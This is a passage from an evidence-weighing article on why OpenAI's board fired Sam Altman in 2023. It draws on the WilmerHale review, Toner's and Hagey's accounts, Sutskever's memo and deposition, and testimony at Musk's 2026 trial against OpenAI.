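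That last phrase doesn't rule out that the directors were right, since a board can have good reasons to fire a chief executive without being obliged to. The summary also doesn't address whether Altman had been candid. It calls the board's public statement an accurate account of the directors' "decision and rationales", which means that they did distrust him but doesn't establish that their distrust was justified.

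The committee had reason to want the matter to end quietly, because it belonged to a board that existed only because Altman had won. The same announcement expressed full confidence in him and restored his board seat. Still, the review is the only inquiry whose investigators had both the documents and the cooperation of people on each side. Its finding that safety and the pace of development did not cause the firing counts against the Journal's "battle royale" subheading.

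### Toner's examples

In May 2024 Toner gave the kind of examples that the executives had demanded. She said on The TED AI Show podcast that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and "in some cases" resorted to "outright lying", Fortune (2024) reported. According to PYMNTS, her main examples were that the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, that Altman did not disclose his involvement with OpenAI's startup fund, and that he gave them inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes on multiple occasions.

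Zilis, who was a director when ChatGPT came out, later supported the first example. She testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She is hardly neutral, since she works for Musk and is the mother of four of his children, but nobody seems to dispute that Altman did not tell the board beforehand. It is less clear how much this matters. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show* points out that the underlying model had been publicly available since March 2022 and that nobody expected ChatGPT to become so popular. Altman's silence would be clear misconduct if the board had told him to report such launches in advance, but no such instruction has become public.

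The startup fund is a better example. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman personally owned the $175 million fund, so OpenAI's investors would not have shared in its profits. He said that the arrangement was temporary and for tax reasons, and that he did not benefit from it. That may be true, but the directors complained that he had not told them, and a board needs to know about a chief executive's outside holdings even when they earn him nothing.

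Toner was defending a decision that had cost her a board seat, and she'd had six months to choose her examples. Still, the interview shows that the directors' silence in November 2023 didn't prove they had nothing to say.

### Murati's double role

The largest revision to the Journal's 2023 article came from Hagey, who co-wrote it. On 28 March 2025 the Journal published an excerpt from her book on Altman, *The Optimist*. She drew on dozens of interviews with insiders, according to Al-Sibai's *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*.

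In the 2023 article, OpenAI's executives demanded examples of Altman's dishonesty and the directors gave none. Hagey later reported that Murati, who was leading those executives, had herself given the board "some of the most detailed evidence of Altman's management failings". According to a passage quoted by Reece (2025), the directors felt unable to reveal this. They had counted on her to calm the staff while they looked for a permanent chief executive, but she led a revolt against them. At one meeting, she and other executives said the executive team would quit unless the directors explained the firing or resigned within 30 minutes.

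On Hagey's account, the directors had plenty of examples, but describing them would have exposed the person they had just put in charge. OpenAI's outside lawyer had also advised them to limit what they said, and they may well have refused for both reasons. A reader in November 2023 could easily have concluded from the refusal that they had no examples.

Neither reason fully excuses the directors. As thezvi objected, protecting Murati from her colleagues does not explain why the directors could not talk to her. According to the same post, they never told her why they had fired Altman, even when they asked her to replace him. She may not have realized how much they had relied on what she gave them.

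Murati's complaints were mostly about management. Brockman reported to her but went directly to Altman when he and Murati disagreed. After she criticized Altman's behavior, he brought the head of human resources to their one-on-one meetings until she said she would not share her feedback with the board. If that is accurate, it is more serious than the quarrel with Brockman, because it meant keeping information from the board, whose job was to supervise Altman.

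Hagey's excerpt still depended largely on unnamed sources, and thezvi speculated that Murati was one of them. Six months after the excerpt appeared, OpenAI's lawyer read two sentences from it to Sutskever, who was under oath. He confirmed the first, that he had been waiting for the board's makeup to change before trying to replace Altman. He corrected the other, that he had expected employees to cheer the firing, and said he had only expected them not to "feel strongly either way". He also said he had not spoken to Hagey for the piece.

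### Sutskever's memo

Sutskever gave that testimony on 1 October 2025, in a deposition for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a partial copy posted online, is the most detailed first-hand account of how the case for removing Altman developed.

Sutskever had been talking to the three outside directors about Altman, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. He produced a 52-page memo whose first page alleged a "consistent pattern of lying" and accused Altman of undermining his executives and setting them against each other. Sutskever sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would "find a way to make [the discussions] disappear". Asked what action he had thought appropriate against Altman, he answered "Termination." He also wrote a memo criticizing Brockman.

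The memo predates the firing, so nobody can have invented its contents afterwards to justify the decision. It is strong evidence of what the directors had been told, but much weaker evidence that Altman did what it alleges, as OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, showed in her questioning.

Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, as did the memo's claim that Y Combinator, the startup incubator Altman once ran, had pushed him out for similar behavior. Murati had attributed this claim to Lightcap, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. Murati also told Sutskever that the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman, and he did not check that with Brockman. The memo named several colleagues who could have confirmed or denied particular incidents. Sutskever had not spoken to those Eddy asked him about, and he knew of no discussion among the directors about doing so. Asked why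 not, he said it hadn't occurred to him. "I fully believed the information that Mira was giving me," he said.

Much of Sutskever's memo restated evidence from Murati, so the two senior executives' complaints were less independent than they appeared. The memo also contained some evidence of his own. For example, he testified that Altman had told him and another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Sutskever said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", though he denied having learned facts that changed his view. He called the removal process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience, which agrees with WilmerHale's findings.

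Sutskever also thought Toner's paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point he told Altman he supported removing her. So Altman had some support on the board for her removal, whatever he said about McCauley. Sutskever also described a short-lived proposal, the weekend after the firing, for OpenAI to merge with its competitor Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over. He was "very unhappy" about it. He recalled that the other directors were more open to it, Toner most of all, but that it failed because of practical obstacles Anthropic raised. He did not know which company approached the other first.

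Sutskever voted for the firing and now runs a competing company, Safe Superintelligence, which gives him reasons to justify his vote. But he still owned a stake in OpenAI that had gained value since he left, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees, so testimony that hurt its chief executive had no obvious financial benefit for him.

In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that centered on the memo. The article ran to 16,000 words, according to the podcast episode *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026). According to Techzine's *OpenAI CEO under fire*, the reporters had more than 100 interviews and about seventy pages of Slack messages and personnel documents that Sutskever had compiled. The page count may be higher than the memo's 52 because it includes the Brockman memo. The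 reporters also had notes by Dario Amodei, a former head of research at OpenAI, who wrote that the company's problem was "Sam himself". Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quotes their description of the material as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

Amodei's notes matter because he formed his opinion of Altman without relying on Murati's screenshots. But he had a long-standing quarrel with Altman and left to found Anthropic. In his memo, Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting Amodei's demands to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired.

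### Claims about safety reviews

Three of the later allegations concern the joint safety board, which witnesses also called the Deployment Safety Board, or DSB.

Two of the allegations come from Hagey's book. The first is that Altman said the panel had approved three GPT-4 enhancements when it had approved only one. The second is that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval and Altman did not tell the directors. Summaries of the excerpt differ on whether he was to blame for the test itself. thezvi's summary says he allowed it, while *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* faults him only for not telling the board. Toner's public claim that he misinformed the board about safety processes broadly supports both allegations, but she may well have been Hagey's source for them, so it can't be counted as independent confirmation.

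The third allegation has better evidence. According to Murati, Altman told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the panel. She checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing" (quoted in Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath*, 2026). Hagey had identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, and reported that the head lawyer denied giving such advice.

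Sutskever's memo had a section on this incident, but it adds little. All its screenshots came from Murati, he had never asked Kwon about the incident, and he admitted that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the panel or whether Altman had wanted it to. Murati's testimony is much stronger evidence because she heard both men. She gave it in a video deposition, under threat of perjury, as Futurism noted. She now runs a competing AI company, Thinking Machines Lab, but the allegation was already in Sutskever's memo in 2023, before she had that company. Her testimony establishes a contradiction more firmly than an intention to deceive, so Altman may have misunderstood something a lawyer had told him.

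Nobody has shown that the model was dangerous. Even thezvi, a harsh critic of Altman, thought the decision to skip the review was "not crazy" and objected instead to the alleged lie. Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, made a similar point at the trial about a model and the DSB. She said the model did not pose a huge risk, but OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

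David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a nonprofit board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. But The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Musk's lawyers had paid him at least $300,000 and asked him to assume that the allegation was true. He was assessing how serious the conduct would be, and had no knowledge of what Altman said to Murati.

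These allegations are about whether Altman told the truth about the reviews, so they are compatible with WilmerHale's finding that safety concerns did not cause the firing.

### The trial

Musk's case reached a jury in Oakland in the spring of 2026. He accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning OpenAI's charitable mission for profit, and his lawyers used the 2023 firing to attack Altman's honesty.

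Toner testified by video that there was "no one single cause". She said the directors had acted on a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, and that the process began when Sutskever confided in her, according to Ortutay and O'Brien's *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026). McCauley, also by video, said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" and that senior leaders had come to the board with concerns. Her sworn testimony supports the main point of the Washington Post's anonymously sourced report of December 2023. Both women lost their board seats over the decision and have reputations to defend, but their explanation has stayed much the same since Toner's first interview with the Journal.

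Murati testified that Altman was "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", had undermined her and was at times deceptive. The Khaleej Times reported that she also said he was "creating chaos". Bloomberg reported that she said this about Musk, probably by mistake, since Musk had left OpenAI's board in 2018 and her other complaints were about Altman.

But Murati also testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She said that after the firing "OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart." This supports the Journal's 2023 report that executives warned the directors of a collapse, and suggests that at least one of them believed it. But her prediction was also partly a threat, because the danger came largely from staff preparing to leave, and she was among the leaders of that revolt.

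Murati's wish to keep Altman is hard to reconcile with Sutskever's testimony, five days later, that he had discussed removing Altman with her "for a long time", as Reuters reported. Trial evidence also showed her privately supporting the board's decision while she was in touch with Altman about his return, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, a summary of a Verge article. She may have changed her mind when she saw how the staff reacted. Sutskever did much the same. He testified that he signed the letter supporting Altman's return because he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed, and he did not withdraw the memo's accusations.

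Altman testified on 12 May. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, listed Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as people who had testified that Altman lied to or misled them. Altman replied that he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). He would not concede that the board had fired him for lying and blamed it all on miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, which is close to WilmerHale's wording. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he said.

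He had more to lose than any other witness, because Musk wanted the court to remove him from OpenAI's leadership. His denial was also very general. The Associated Press, Bloomberg and Mendocino Voice reports of his testimony include no specific answer about what he told Murati about the lawyers or what he told the directors about GPT-4. Such a denial is hard to disprove, but it gives readers little to weigh against Murati's specific account of two conflicting conversations.

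On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had filed his claims too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the case, and Musk said he would appeal, according to Ortutay's *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI* (2026). The jury did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity, as Michigan Public (2026) noted. It also did not decide whose account of the firing was true. Even a verdict on the merits might not have settled that, because Musk was suing over OpenAI's mission and its founders' profits, and a jury could have ruled on both without deciding whether Altman had lied to his board.
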